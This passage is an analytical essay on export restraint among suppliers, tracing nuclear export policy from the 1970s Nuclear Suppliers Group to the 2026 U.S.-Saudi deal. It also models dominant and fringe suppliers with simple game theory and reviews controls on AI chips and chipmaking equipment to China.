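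The quota does not, however, address a buyer that wants the plant more than the reactor. Pakistan was not buying French reactors to get fuel. A buyer like this could offer a high price for the plant alone, and the supplier could accept without losing its guaranteed reactor sales. The group would still need a way to punish that supplier.

Ribicoff wanted the United States to threaten to stop supplying enriched uranium to France and West Germany if they refused a fair division. A Congressional Research Service analysis showed how dependent they were on that supply. In 1981 West German reactors would need almost 4 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment, while the country's share of Urenco's output would be only about 0.6 million. The only other large supplier was the Soviet Union, and Ribicoff doubted that either ally would rely on Moscow.

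The threat might have worked, but it would have done harm even if nobody carried it out. Customers were already asking for their own enrichment plants because they doubted American supply, and a threat to cut off two close allies would have given them another reason. The State Department promised to find out whether unfair competitive practices existed, but it supported neither market-sharing nor a confrontation.

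### France and West Germany stop exporting reprocessing plants

In 1976 the United States asked the growing suppliers' group to support a lasting halt to exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Most members, including France, were receptive. The National Security Archive records that West Germany was uncomfortable, partly because of its contract with Brazil.

France announced on 16 December 1976 that, until further notice, it would authorise no more export sales of reprocessing plants. West Germany followed in June 1977, announcing that it would grant no more licences to export such plants, also until further notice. Neither decision applied to existing contracts, so France could still supply Pakistan and West Germany could still supply Brazil. Neither government promised to stop exporting enrichment plants.

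Neither government is known to have made its decision conditional on the other's. France acted first, so it could not have been responding to a West German ban, though it may have hoped to encourage one. The West German decision looks more like a response, since it came six months after the French one and Cleary describes West Germany as following in France's footsteps. But it also came two months after Schmidt had secured the Brazilian contract, when he had much less to lose from a ban on further exports.

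France's later conduct is better evidence than the announcements. In 1978 it gave up the Pakistani plant even though West Germany was keeping its contract with Brazil. If France's restraint had depended strictly on West Germany's, that contract would have given it a good excuse to go ahead. The two bans are therefore best described as parallel restraint. The group agreed on them in spirit, but no known text tied them together.

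They also came without the market quotas that Ribicoff had thought necessary, which is some evidence against his belief that commercial rivalry would defeat any other approach. The evidence is weak, because reactor orders from developing countries were slowing and suppliers gave up little by making promises about future sales. The cancelled Pakistani contract is stronger evidence, since France gave up an actual sale.

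### Why the meetings stopped, and what restarted them

The Carter administration reversed Kissinger's policy and pressed the group to adopt full-scope safeguards. Most members agreed, but France and West Germany still refused. French officials complained of isolation, which Kissinger had promised to prevent, and said the group had "fully achieved" its objectives. They talked of leaving or opposing further meetings. Washington persuaded them to stay but failed to win their agreement to full-scope safeguards.

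In September 1977 the members agreed to publish their guidelines, partly to answer complaints about a secret cartel. The IAEA published them in February 1978, and the group did not meet again until 1991. Stewart argues that the members stopped meeting deliberately, because they could not settle the dispute over full-scope safeguards and did not want to meet only to discuss other business. Carter was also concentrating on reprocessing, and he cared more about getting France to cancel its sale to Pakistan than about the group's broader work.

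The guidelines remained in force after the meetings ended, but members lost the chance to discuss new cases together, as Britain found when it tried to stop Pakistan's purchases of electrical equipment for centrifuges. A consensus rule protects reluctant members from being outvoted, but the other members also let a disagreement on one subject stop work on all the rest, which the rule did not require.

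After the Gulf War, suppliers that had disagreed about the danger all saw that Iraq had built much of its secret weapons programme with imported goods. France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, which removed most of its objection to demanding treaty-style inspection from its customers. The group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply that year, but its guidelines still called only for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

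### From a proposed ban to the G8's yearly pauses

The exposure of Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network made those plants a priority again. Khan, who had led Pakistan's centrifuge programme, had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In a speech on 11 February 2004, President George W. Bush called on the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. Under his proposal, states that gave up such plants would get reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price.

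The proposal, which any member could veto, divided the group by what its members already owned. The United States, France, Russia and the Urenco countries would lose very little, since they could go on enriching and selling uranium. Canada mined a great deal of uranium but had no enrichment plant, and it wanted to keep the option of enriching that uranium before export. Brazil and Argentina, by then both members, also objected to a permanent division between countries that could have the technology and countries that could not.

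The G8, a group of eight large economies that then included Russia, could move faster. At a summit in June 2004, its leaders agreed not to start new transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to additional states for one year, while the suppliers' group worked on permanent rules. They renewed the pause in 2005, 2006 and 2007. Canada, a G8 member, went along with the pause, which committed it to much less than the ban.

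In 2008 the United States stopped insisting on a ban and accepted that the suppliers' group would have to judge buyers by criteria. At that year's summit, G8 members replaced the pause with a condition that they could transfer enrichment equipment to a new state only in a form the buyer could not copy. Under such a *black box* arrangement, the supplier installs and maintains the centrifuges, and the buyer runs the plant without learning how to make them. Urenco's plant in New Mexico works much this way. In 2009 the G8 members agreed to apply the suppliers' group's draft criteria for a year, until the full group could adopt them.

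### The 2011 criteria

In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that members should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment or technology unless the buyer meets certain criteria. The buyer must be a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply fully with it, and follow the group's export guidelines. The IAEA's staff must not have reported the buyer to the agency's board for a serious breach of its inspection agreement. The buyer must also promise not to use the plant for explosives and not to pass the technology on without consent.

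The buyer must also have full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more sites. The protocol requirement was the hardest to negotiate because Brazil and Argentina had not accepted one. For the time being, the final text accepts a regional inspection arrangement instead, such as the one Brazil and Argentina share. For enrichment plants, suppliers should use black-box arrangements as far as practicable.

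The treaty test excluded India, although the group had exempted India from its full-scope rule in 2008. Each supplier may also consider factors beyond the listed tests, at its own discretion. Meeting every test therefore does not entitle a buyer to a plant, and a supplier can refuse without proving the buyer unfit.

### What each kind of rule encourages

The ban, the pause and the criteria asked suppliers to give up different amounts and gave buyers different reasons to cooperate.

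| | Ban on new recipients | One-year pause | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a supplier gives up | All future sales to new states | Sales for a year | Sales to buyers that fail the tests |
| What a buyer can do to qualify | Build a full-scale plant by itself | Wait | Accept inspection and other conditions |
| What happens if members cannot agree on a change | The ban continues | The pause expires | The criteria continue |

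A supplier loses little by joining a pause if the buyer is willing to wait. Suppose an order would earn the supplier a profit of 10, and it values profit a year from now at 90% of profit today. Delaying the sale by a year costs it 1, while a permanent ban costs it 10. This helps explain why Canada could accept repeated pauses while opposing the ban. By the same reasoning, a pause does little to discourage a buyer that expects it to end.

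A pause also favours whichever member is keenest to sell, because it lapses unless every member agrees to renew it. At each summit, a reluctant government can ask for looser terms or for something else in return for its agreement. Standing criteria, once adopted, stay in force unless every member agrees to change them. The consensus rule that weakened the criteria during negotiation therefore now lets a single cautious member stop others from loosening them.

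The proposed American ban exempted states that already had a working plant, so a country that might want one later had a reason to start building before the rule took effect. Argentina announced in 2006 that it would restart its enrichment plant, though it had its own reasons and the proposal may have made no difference. The criteria instead give buyers a reason to accept stricter inspection. But one supplier can decide that a buyer meets the criteria and approve the sale while another uses its discretion to refuse the same buyer, and neither breaks the rules.

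The group's 2011 criteria for these plants still appear to be in force in 2026. Changing them would take the agreement of all 48 members, including Russia and the United States. Suppliers have had few occasions to test the criteria, since the Congressional Research Service found in 2014 that no state was planning to transfer either technology. That could change if the United States, which has been negotiating nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia, agrees to let the kingdom enrich uranium.

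## What changes when one supplier dominates

A dominant supplier depends less on its rivals than the suppliers in the one-order model do. If it stops selling, the buyer runs short even if every smaller supplier keeps selling.

### The supplier that gains by acting alone

Suppose a dominant supplier provides 70 per cent of what a buyer wants and a fringe supplier provides the other 30 per cent. Neither can supply more, and the harm to each is proportional to the quantity the buyer gets. The dominant supplier earns a profit of 5 and would suffer a harm of 40 if the buyer got the full quantity. The fringe supplier earns 3 and would suffer 6.

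| | Dominant supplier's result | Fringe supplier's result |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell | −35 | −3 |
| Only the dominant supplier sells | −23 | −4.2 |
| Only the fringe supplier sells | −12 | 1.2 |
| Neither sells | 0 | 0 |

Each supplier's best choice is the same whatever the other does. The dominant supplier loses 5 by refusing to sell but avoids 28 of harm, so it refuses. The fringe supplier would lose 3 by refusing and avoid only 1.8 of harm, so it sells.

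In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group like this *privileged*, meaning that at least one member values a shared benefit enough to provide it without help. A privileged group avoids the deadlock in which everyone waits for somebody else to go first. In the example, the buyer loses 70 per cent of its supply without any agreement between the suppliers.

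A large market share does not by itself make a group privileged, because the main seller may not be the supplier that expects the most harm. If the dominant supplier's harm were 7 instead of 40, refusing would spare it only 4.9, so it would sell.

In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), the political scientist Duncan Snidal extended the idea to small groups of leaders. He disputed the view that international cooperation depends on a single leading power. Several large states can provide the benefit together if each gains from their joint effort, even when smaller states contribute nothing.

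Suppose two suppliers each hold 35 per cent of the market, earn 3 and suffer 8 in harm. A supplier that refuses alone avoids only 2.8 of that harm, less than the profit it gives up. If both refuse, each avoids 5.6, which is more than that profit. They can therefore refuse without the fringe, but each would do slightly better if only the other refused, so they need conditional restraint between themselves. Snidal argued that a leading power's decline could improve cooperation, since states that had relied on it would have a reason to contribute.

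### Why smaller suppliers free-ride

Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), they argued that a large member has so much at stake that it pays for strong defences whatever its allies do. A small ally already has that protection, and anything it adds makes little difference. In figures for 1964, NATO members with bigger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, a tendency Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small.

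Free-riding on export restraint can be more profitable than free-riding on an ally's defence spending. An ally that free-rides can save money but isn't paid for cutting its own defences, whereas smaller suppliers gain revenue when a dominant supplier refuses an order and the customer buys from them instead.

### An empty threat

The fringe supplier ends up at 1.2 if it alone sells, but at −3 if both sell. So the dominant supplier might make its restraint conditional by announcing that it will sell if the fringe supplier does. A fringe supplier that believed this would refuse to sell, since refusing leaves it at zero rather than −3.

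The dominant supplier may threaten to sell if the fringe supplier does, but the fringe supplier has little reason to believe it. Once the fringe supplier has sold, the dominant supplier has already suffered 12 of harm. Selling too would bring it a profit of 5 and a further 28 of harm, so it would do better not to carry out the threat. The fringe supplier can work that out in advance. The same large stake that leads the dominant supplier to act alone makes its threat empty, so its restraint is in effect unilateral, even if it calls it conditional.

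The threat is easier to believe when the first sale does most of the damage, as the sale of a single reprocessing plant might. If the fringe supplier's sale alone caused 90 per cent of the full harm, the dominant supplier would add only 4 in harm by selling too, less than its profit of 5. But a threat that adds so little harm also deters very little. If the fringe supplier's profit were 3, the threat would change its decision only if the full harm to it were between 3 and about 3.3.

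Repeated orders help somewhat. If the dominant supplier carries out the threat once, it loses 23 compared with holding back. If that persuades the fringe supplier to stop for good, the dominant supplier saves 12 on every later order, which is worthwhile if its δ is at least 0.66. However, the fringe supplier may doubt that the dominant supplier would take that loss twice, and the buyer keeps whatever it has bought.

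Paying this fringe supplier to refuse is much cheaper. Any payment above 1.2 would persuade it, and its refusal is worth 12 to the dominant supplier. Threatening it with a penalty above 1.2 in an unrelated trade would also work, and the United States has made such threats against allied suppliers.

### How much the fringe replaces

When a dominant supplier withholds an input, the price rises, which gives smaller suppliers a reason to make more of it, and they often can. The standard economic model of a dominant firm with small competitors gives a rough estimate of how much of the withheld supply they replace.

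Let s be the dominant supplier's share of the market. Let e be the fringe's elasticity of supply, the percentage by which its output rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. Let d be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases in response to the same rise.

Suppose the dominant supplier withholds a small quantity and the price rises by x per cent. The fringe makes up 1 − s of the market, so its extra output equals (1 − s)ex per cent of the market. Buyers cut their purchases by dx per cent. Together, the extra output and the lost purchases must equal the quantity withheld. The replacement rate is the fringe's part of that total, and x cancels out:

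r = (1 − s)e / ((1 − s)e + d)

If e is 2 and d is 0.5, the fringe replaces 55 per cent of what a supplier with 70 per cent of the market withholds, but only 29 per cent if the supplier has 90 per cent. The table shows the result for other values, with d still at 0.5.

| Dominant supplier's share | Fringe can barely expand (e = 0.2) | Fringe can expand (e = 2) | Fringe can expand easily (e = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
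| 90% | 4% | 29% | 44% |
| 70% | 11% | 55% | 71% |
| 50% | 17% | 67% | 80% |

New capacity raises the replacement rate in two ways. Fringe suppliers with spare capacity can respond more strongly to a higher price, which raises e, and the dominant supplier's share falls as they win customers. Restraint may speed up the growth of capacity, because higher prices help fringe suppliers pay for new factories. A refusal that works well for two years, while the fringe is short of capacity, may have much less effect after ten.

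The fringe also replaces more of the withheld supply when demand falls little as the price rises, as it does for a critical input because buyers have no good substitute. If d is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the fringe replaces 86 per cent of what a supplier with a 70 per cent share withholds, up from 55 per cent.

The formula is accurate only for small cuts. If the supplier with 70 per cent stopped selling altogether and the elasticities stayed the same, the price would rise by about 62 per cent and the fringe would replace 69 per cent of the lost supply. To do so, the fringe would have to produce 2.6 times as much as before, which it could rarely do quickly. But if the dominant supplier cuts off only one country, fringe suppliers can send that country goods they would have sold elsewhere, without building new capacity, and the dominant supplier can supply the customers they leave.

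Restraint can still be worthwhile for a dominant supplier acting alone, even if the fringe replaces much of the withheld supply. In the example, the dominant supplier avoids 28 of harm if the fringe replaces nothing, and about 12.7 if it replaces 55 per cent. The supplier gives up a profit of 5, so restraint remains worthwhile until the fringe replaces about 82 per cent.

### How the United States lost its lead in nuclear exports

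American firms won 86 per cent of reactor exports in the non-communist world between 1970 and 1973, according to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* (2022). The US government helped them with cheap fuel and export loans. The country's position was already weakening by 1976, when Senator Ribicoff put the American share of all nuclear exports at 70 per cent.

In his article, held at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Ribicoff wrote that the United States had missed a chance to restrain French and West German nuclear exports. Both countries had developed their nuclear industries with American technology, equipment and fuel. The United States could have supplied these on condition that both countries follow its own policy of selling only reactors and low-enriched fuel to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It did not ask for that commitment at first, and by the time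 it did, both countries were competitors with plants to sell.

The United States also turned away fuel customers. *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby 1979) explains that the Atomic Energy Commission announced in January 1973 that it would offer only long-term contracts. Customers had to commit eight years before they needed their first fuel and faced heavy penalties for cancelling. By July 1974 the commission had signed these contracts for 166,000 megawatts of reactor capacity and had unfilled requests for another 91,000. Foreign customers accounted for 75,000 of those. The commission stopped taking orders that year, and Congress later blocked the Ford administration's attempts to expand capacity.

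Neff and Jacoby attribute the new contracts mainly to American plans for private companies to take over enrichment. Some foreign reactor makers at first suspected that the contracts were meant to win orders for American firms. The contracts could also have looked like an attempt to lock in customers before European enrichment plants could compete for them. Whatever the motive, customers lost confidence in American supply.

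Buyers refused by the United States already had alternatives. Urenco dated from 1970 and the French-led Eurodif consortium from 1972. European utilities had also been signing contracts for Soviet enrichment since 1970, and by 1977 the Soviet Union was supplying most of the European Community's enriched uranium. The American refusals therefore drove customers to existing rival suppliers just as those suppliers were expanding.

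Congress then tightened the terms of American supply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required customers to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors and to get American consent before reprocessing American fuel. Most competing suppliers demanded less. The American share of reactor exports in the non-communist world was 39 per cent between 1978 and 1980.

The Act probably does not explain most of that fall, because American firms had won only half the export orders in 1975. In 1980 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, could not measure the overall effect of stricter export policies, although it concluded that they were a significant reason American firms lost contracts in Brazil and Iran. But Brazil chose West Germany three years before the Act, so earlier American refusals must have mattered there. American reactor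 makers were also losing their home market, where the number of planned new plants fell from 125 in 1974 to two by 1984.

The Act even led the United States to arrange for another country to replace its exports. In late 1980 the Carter administration narrowly won congressional approval to ship more fuel to India's reactors at Tarapur, although the shipment was hard to reconcile with the new law. The Reagan administration avoided this conflict by arranging for France to supply India instead, and did the same for South Africa.

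Russia now leads in reactor exports and enrichment. It exported 16 power reactors between 1990 and 2020, while the United States exported six. The last American-owned enrichment plant closed in 2013. China's exports are growing, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China and Russia as dominating the nuclear market.

*The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* attributes Russia's success largely to state support, which is easier for an authoritarian government to sustain when the public turns against nuclear power. Russia lent Bangladesh 90 per cent of the cost of its plant, for example, with 28 years to repay. Russia also takes back spent fuel from reactors it builds abroad. This keeps plutonium out of customers' hands, as Ribicoff had wanted, and gives them less reason to build reprocessing plants. But Russia also uses nuclear exports to gain political influence, so by refusing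 a customer it could lose influence as well as the profit on the order.

### Exceptions for favoured buyers

A dominant supplier can also weaken restraint by making an exception for a buyer it favours. The exception reduces the pressure that might have stopped the fringe supplier from selling, because a government cannot easily punish a sale that resembles one of its own. It does not change the fringe supplier's gain from selling, which in the example is 1.2 whether or not the dominant supplier sells.

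India was the most important nuclear exception. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of its facilities were closed to inspectors, so it did not meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's full-inspection rule. In 2005 the Bush administration began negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement with India. The United States was no longer the largest reactor exporter, but it was still the most influential supporter of the rules. Its officials hoped to revive the American nuclear industry, build closer ties with India and counterbalance China.

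The Nuclear Suppliers Group approved an exemption for India in September 2008, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for stricter terms. India promised to separate its civilian and military programmes and open the civilian one to inspectors. It also said it would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it.

Defenders of the exemption pointed out that India had kept its weapons through more than thirty years of isolation and would not give them up. They argued that inspecting some of its reactors was better than inspecting very few, and that India had a good record of not spreading its technology. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons, and that India would enjoy the main benefit of the treaty without joining it.

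China soon made a similar sale to Pakistan, which was also outside the treaty. In 2010 it confirmed plans to build two more reactors at Chashma, where it had built one and was completing another. The United States said the sale needed the group's approval. China replied that the reactors came under an agreement it had made before joining the group in 2004, and went ahead without an exemption. It later built two larger reactors near Karachi.

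China would probably have built the Chashma reactors even without the Indian precedent, since it had supplied Pakistan for years and had its own legal argument. But the United States had just won an exception for its partner India, which made its objection to the reactors less persuasive.

The exemption also opened India's market to every member of the group. Russia, which was already building reactors there, went on to build more. According to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, American firms had built only four reactors abroad since 2000, all in China.

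### Enrichment in Saudi Arabia

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement that could lead to an enrichment plant in the kingdom. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement, according to Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026).

The American and Saudi governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If they decide that it does, American companies and their foreign suppliers would build a plant that would at first enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent, Ynetnews' *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons* reports. A further study would consider raising the limit to 20 per cent. Reactors can use uranium at that level, but reaching it takes much of the work needed to make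 weapons material. If the first study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another foreign partner after ten years, Davenport reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

The U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the stricter international inspections of an Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia has instead agreed to a bilateral inspection arrangement, which appears to cover only sites where the two countries cooperate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Two confidential letters accompany the agreement and may contain further terms on enrichment.

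Critics of the agreement point to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's 2018 statement that Saudi Arabia would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran developed one. American intelligence agencies have since concluded that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out a weapons programme. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, a commitment Americans call the *gold standard*.

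The administration's supporters reply that the gold standard is rare, and the Carnegie Endowment accepts that this argument has some merit. Only two of the 26 American agreements now in force meet the standard. Officials also say that American companies would control any plant without sharing its technology, and that the agreement keeps Saudi Arabia from turning to China or Russia. The Washington Examiner (2026) reports that Saudi officials have warned they will turn to those countries, or to Pakistan, if Washington refuses to allow enrichment.

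This defence depends on a high replacement rate, which is much more plausible for reactors than for enrichment plants. Russia and China compete hard to sell reactors, but suppliers have long been reluctant to transfer enrichment technology. Pakistan has that technology and does not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it may be the more serious concern.

The United States could also combine a refusal with other measures. The Washington Examiner argues that it could remind Saudi Arabia how much it depends on American defence systems, and offer competitive reactors and fuel services instead. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* raises the possibility of a Saudi investment in an enrichment plant in the United States, which would give the kingdom a share in the business without a plant on its own soil.

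The agreement may also conflict with the suppliers' group's 2011 criteria, which require an Additional Protocol or a regional equivalent. A bilateral inspection arrangement may not qualify. If it doesn't, Washington would have to seek another exemption or supply the plant despite the criteria. Either choice would make it harder for it to object when another supplier did the same.

President Trump said in July that the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition. It takes effect unless Congress blocks it within a 90-day review period. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to take effect later that month. Democrats won both chambers in November,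 so the next Congress could make the agreement difficult to carry out.

### Nvidia's H200 chips

Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant supplier of chips for training advanced AI. The Trump administration has allowed it to sell one of them, the H200, to Chinese customers case by case. Meanwhile, the US government has been pressing the Netherlands and Japan to sell China fewer chipmaking machines. Allied governments can reasonably ask why their firms should give up Chinese orders while an American firm receives licences.

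Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that Chinese developers will turn to Huawei's chips if they cannot buy American ones, and that sales keep them dependent on American technology. The H200 is also a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Defenders of the licences can add that a chipmaking machine is more dangerous to sell than a chip, because it helps a factory produce chips for years. But a developer can use an H200 immediately, while a new factory may take years to produce anything comparable. The argument about dependence also applies to Dutch machines, since selling them keeps Chinese factories from buying Chinese ones.

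Congress may soon limit the administration's discretion. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act in the annual defence bill. The Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. As she describes it, the ban starts a generation above the H200, so H200 sales could continue but the administration could not license better chips. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the Act would largely turn his stated policy into law.

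Other provisions are meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. Without them, a Chinese developer could rent access to chips it was not allowed to buy.

A dominant firm can resist such limits at home. An earlier measure would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips, but Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have it removed from the defence bill in 2025. The company has since lost some influence in Washington. It says it has stopped selling licensed H200s and tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

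The same defence bill is set to include the MATCH Act, which would further restrict Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. If both measures pass, the allies will have firmer evidence of American restraint on Blackwell chips, because a law is harder for a president to change than a licensing policy. They will have no such assurance about the H200, which the administration could keep licensing.

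## How the United States, the Netherlands and Japan aligned controls on chipmaking equipment

The Dutch government let ASML's export licence for an EUV machine lapse in 2019. The United States gave up no comparable sale in return, because no American firm made such machines. In January 2020 the American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, confirmed that his government had applied pressure. DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) quotes him calling EUV "extremely sensitive technology which does not belong in certain places". A Dutch spokeswoman told Reuters that her government had sovereign discretion over licences. Nothing known about the episode suggests that the Dutch refusal depended on what anyone else sold.

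From 2022 the United States asked the Netherlands and Japan for much broader restrictions, covering tools that firms in more than one country made or could learn to make. Each government therefore had reason to ask what the others would give up.

### The United States moves first

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the rules treated two kinds of equipment differently. Eleven types of tool are useful only for advanced chips, such as processors with features of 16 nanometres or less. Exporters needed a licence to send these anywhere in China, and officials would normally refuse one for a Chinese-owned factory. Many other tools, which can make both advanced and older chips, needed a licence only if the receiving factory made advanced chips.

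The department's export-licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, also required Americans to get a licence to support the production of certain chips in China, which included servicing machines already installed there. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau said it imposed the rule because advanced chips could help China design weapons, modernise its armed forces and run mass surveillance.

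The United States consulted its allies before imposing controls but had no commitment from them. According to CSIS, it acted first partly because Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could. American officials also wanted to show that they would not ask allies to bear costs the United States refused to bear.

No foreign firm made a substitute for the eleven types of tool, so the replacement rate was close to zero at first. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the tools by itself, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese firms had not made these tools because developing them would cost billions and American competitors already held the market. Once American firms had to leave China, a Dutch or Japanese firm could have had that market to itself, so American restraint gave these firms more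 reason to develop substitutes.

### The unpublished understanding of January 2023

The three governments reached an agreement in Washington on 27 January 2023. They did not plan to announce it, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023), and some officials preferred to call it an "understanding". CSIS's sources confirmed two elements: the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China, and would stop their firms from supplying China with what American firms no longer could. The second element went further than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's no-undercut rule, which lets a member sell after consulting.

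American toolmakers feared losing the Chinese market to Dutch and Japanese firms. Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson (2023), in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, that the Dutch and Japanese also feared that foreign competitors would replace them and that they could eventually lose their technological edge. As in an assurance game, each country could worry less about losing business to the other two if all three restricted exports. But the Dutch and Japanese governments also had to work out whether their laws allowed the controls.

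The governments kept the agreement quiet mainly because they feared Chinese retaliation, but the secrecy also made it hard to assess. Of the five terms a conditional commitment needs, outsiders knew roughly whose conduct counted and what those countries had to do. The governments published no test of equivalence, no procedure for settling disputes and no consequence for a breach, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the Netherlands would be free to resume sales if Japan did.

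### Dutch and Japanese rules that named no country

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* lists her three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The controls would cover technologies in which the Netherlands had "a unique and leading position". According to Export Compliance Daily (2023), she wrote that any further restrictions should be multilateral.

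Her letter is the clearest public sign of how the Dutch saw their commitment. They were willing to restrict exports on their own where ASML dominated and rivals could replace little of what it withheld. For other equipment, they wanted other suppliers to restrict exports too.

Japan announced in the same month that it would control 23 types of equipment from July. Its list was wider than the Dutch one, covering tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection as well as lithography. Japan relied on a law that refers to maintaining international peace and security. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind" and that the effect on company earnings would be limited.

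The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September. The Dutch announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), called them "country-neutral", and neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government mentioned the agreement with Washington. The rules require a licence whatever the destination, so their effect on China depends on how officials decide individual applications. CSIS had warned that the Dutch might never publish a change from judging applications case by case to refusing them by default. An American official therefore could not tell from the published rules whether the Dutch were restricting exports as tightly as the United States was.

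Chinese officials objected despite the neutral wording. Qin Gang, the foreign minister, told his Japanese counterpart that Japan should not "help a villain do evil", and China's ambassador in The Hague said his country "won't just swallow this". But at that stage China acted mostly against the United States. It opened a security review of the American memory-chip maker Micron, held up American mergers and challenged the American controls at the World Trade Organization. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The allies' discretion may have protected them, or China may have wanted to keep its remaining suppliers.

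The allies also expected to lose little money at first. ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it did not expect a material effect on its finances. The 2023 rules are therefore weak evidence of whether the Netherlands or Japan would accept a large loss.

### How licensing of two older machines moved to The Hague

The Dutch licence requirement covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV machines, but not two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023 the United States restricted those two on its own, on the grounds that they contained American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty, and ASML struggled with two licensing systems, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

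On 6 September 2024, the day after the United States updated its own rules, the Dutch government announced that it would license exports of both models itself. Reinette Klever, who had succeeded Schreinemacher, gave security as the reason in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). ASML cited a clause of the American regulations as the basis for the change.

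The United States again imposed its control first, and that control stopped applying once the Netherlands had its own. The Netherlands regained the right to decide on sales by agreeing to control machines that the US government already wanted controlled. Dutch officials could still approve a sale that American officials would have refused, so the transfer of licensing authority aligned the two countries' lists of controlled machines more than their licensing decisions.

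### The December 2024 rule

A *foreign direct product rule* extends US licensing to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. In October 2022 the United States applied such rules to advanced chips, but not to the machines that make them. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two rules for those machines.

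One rule covers certain advanced equipment going to China, Macau or other countries on an American restricted list. The other covers a wider range of equipment, but only when it is going to companies that the Bureau has specially marked on the *Entity List*, the US government's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. The Bureau marked these companies mainly because of their role in making advanced chips.

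A foreign machine can depend on American technology in three ways. Its maker may have used American technology or software directly, the factory that built it may rely on major equipment derived from American technology, or the machine may contain a part, such as a chip, from a factory of that kind. Because American tools are so common in chip factories, the Bureau told exporters to presume that any chip came from a factory that relies on them. For listed companies, a single chip inside a machine is therefore a warning sign that the rule applies. When US officials tried to stop the EUV sale in 2018, American components had to make up more than a quarter of a machine's value for US controls to apply.

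The Bureau of Industry and Security then exempted most of the countries whose cooperation it needed. Its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* names 33 of them, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Britain. Exporters in those countries do not need an American licence under the country-wide rule and are generally also exempt from the rule on listed companies. A separate exemption from the country-wide rule covers exporters in any country that "has implemented equivalent controls". Neither exemption covers a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

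| | The 33 named countries | Other countries with equivalent controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for the exemption | They belong to international export-control regimes and have the legal authority to control the equipment | They already control the same equipment |
| If the country loosens its controls | It stays exempt until Washington changes the list | It no longer meets the condition |

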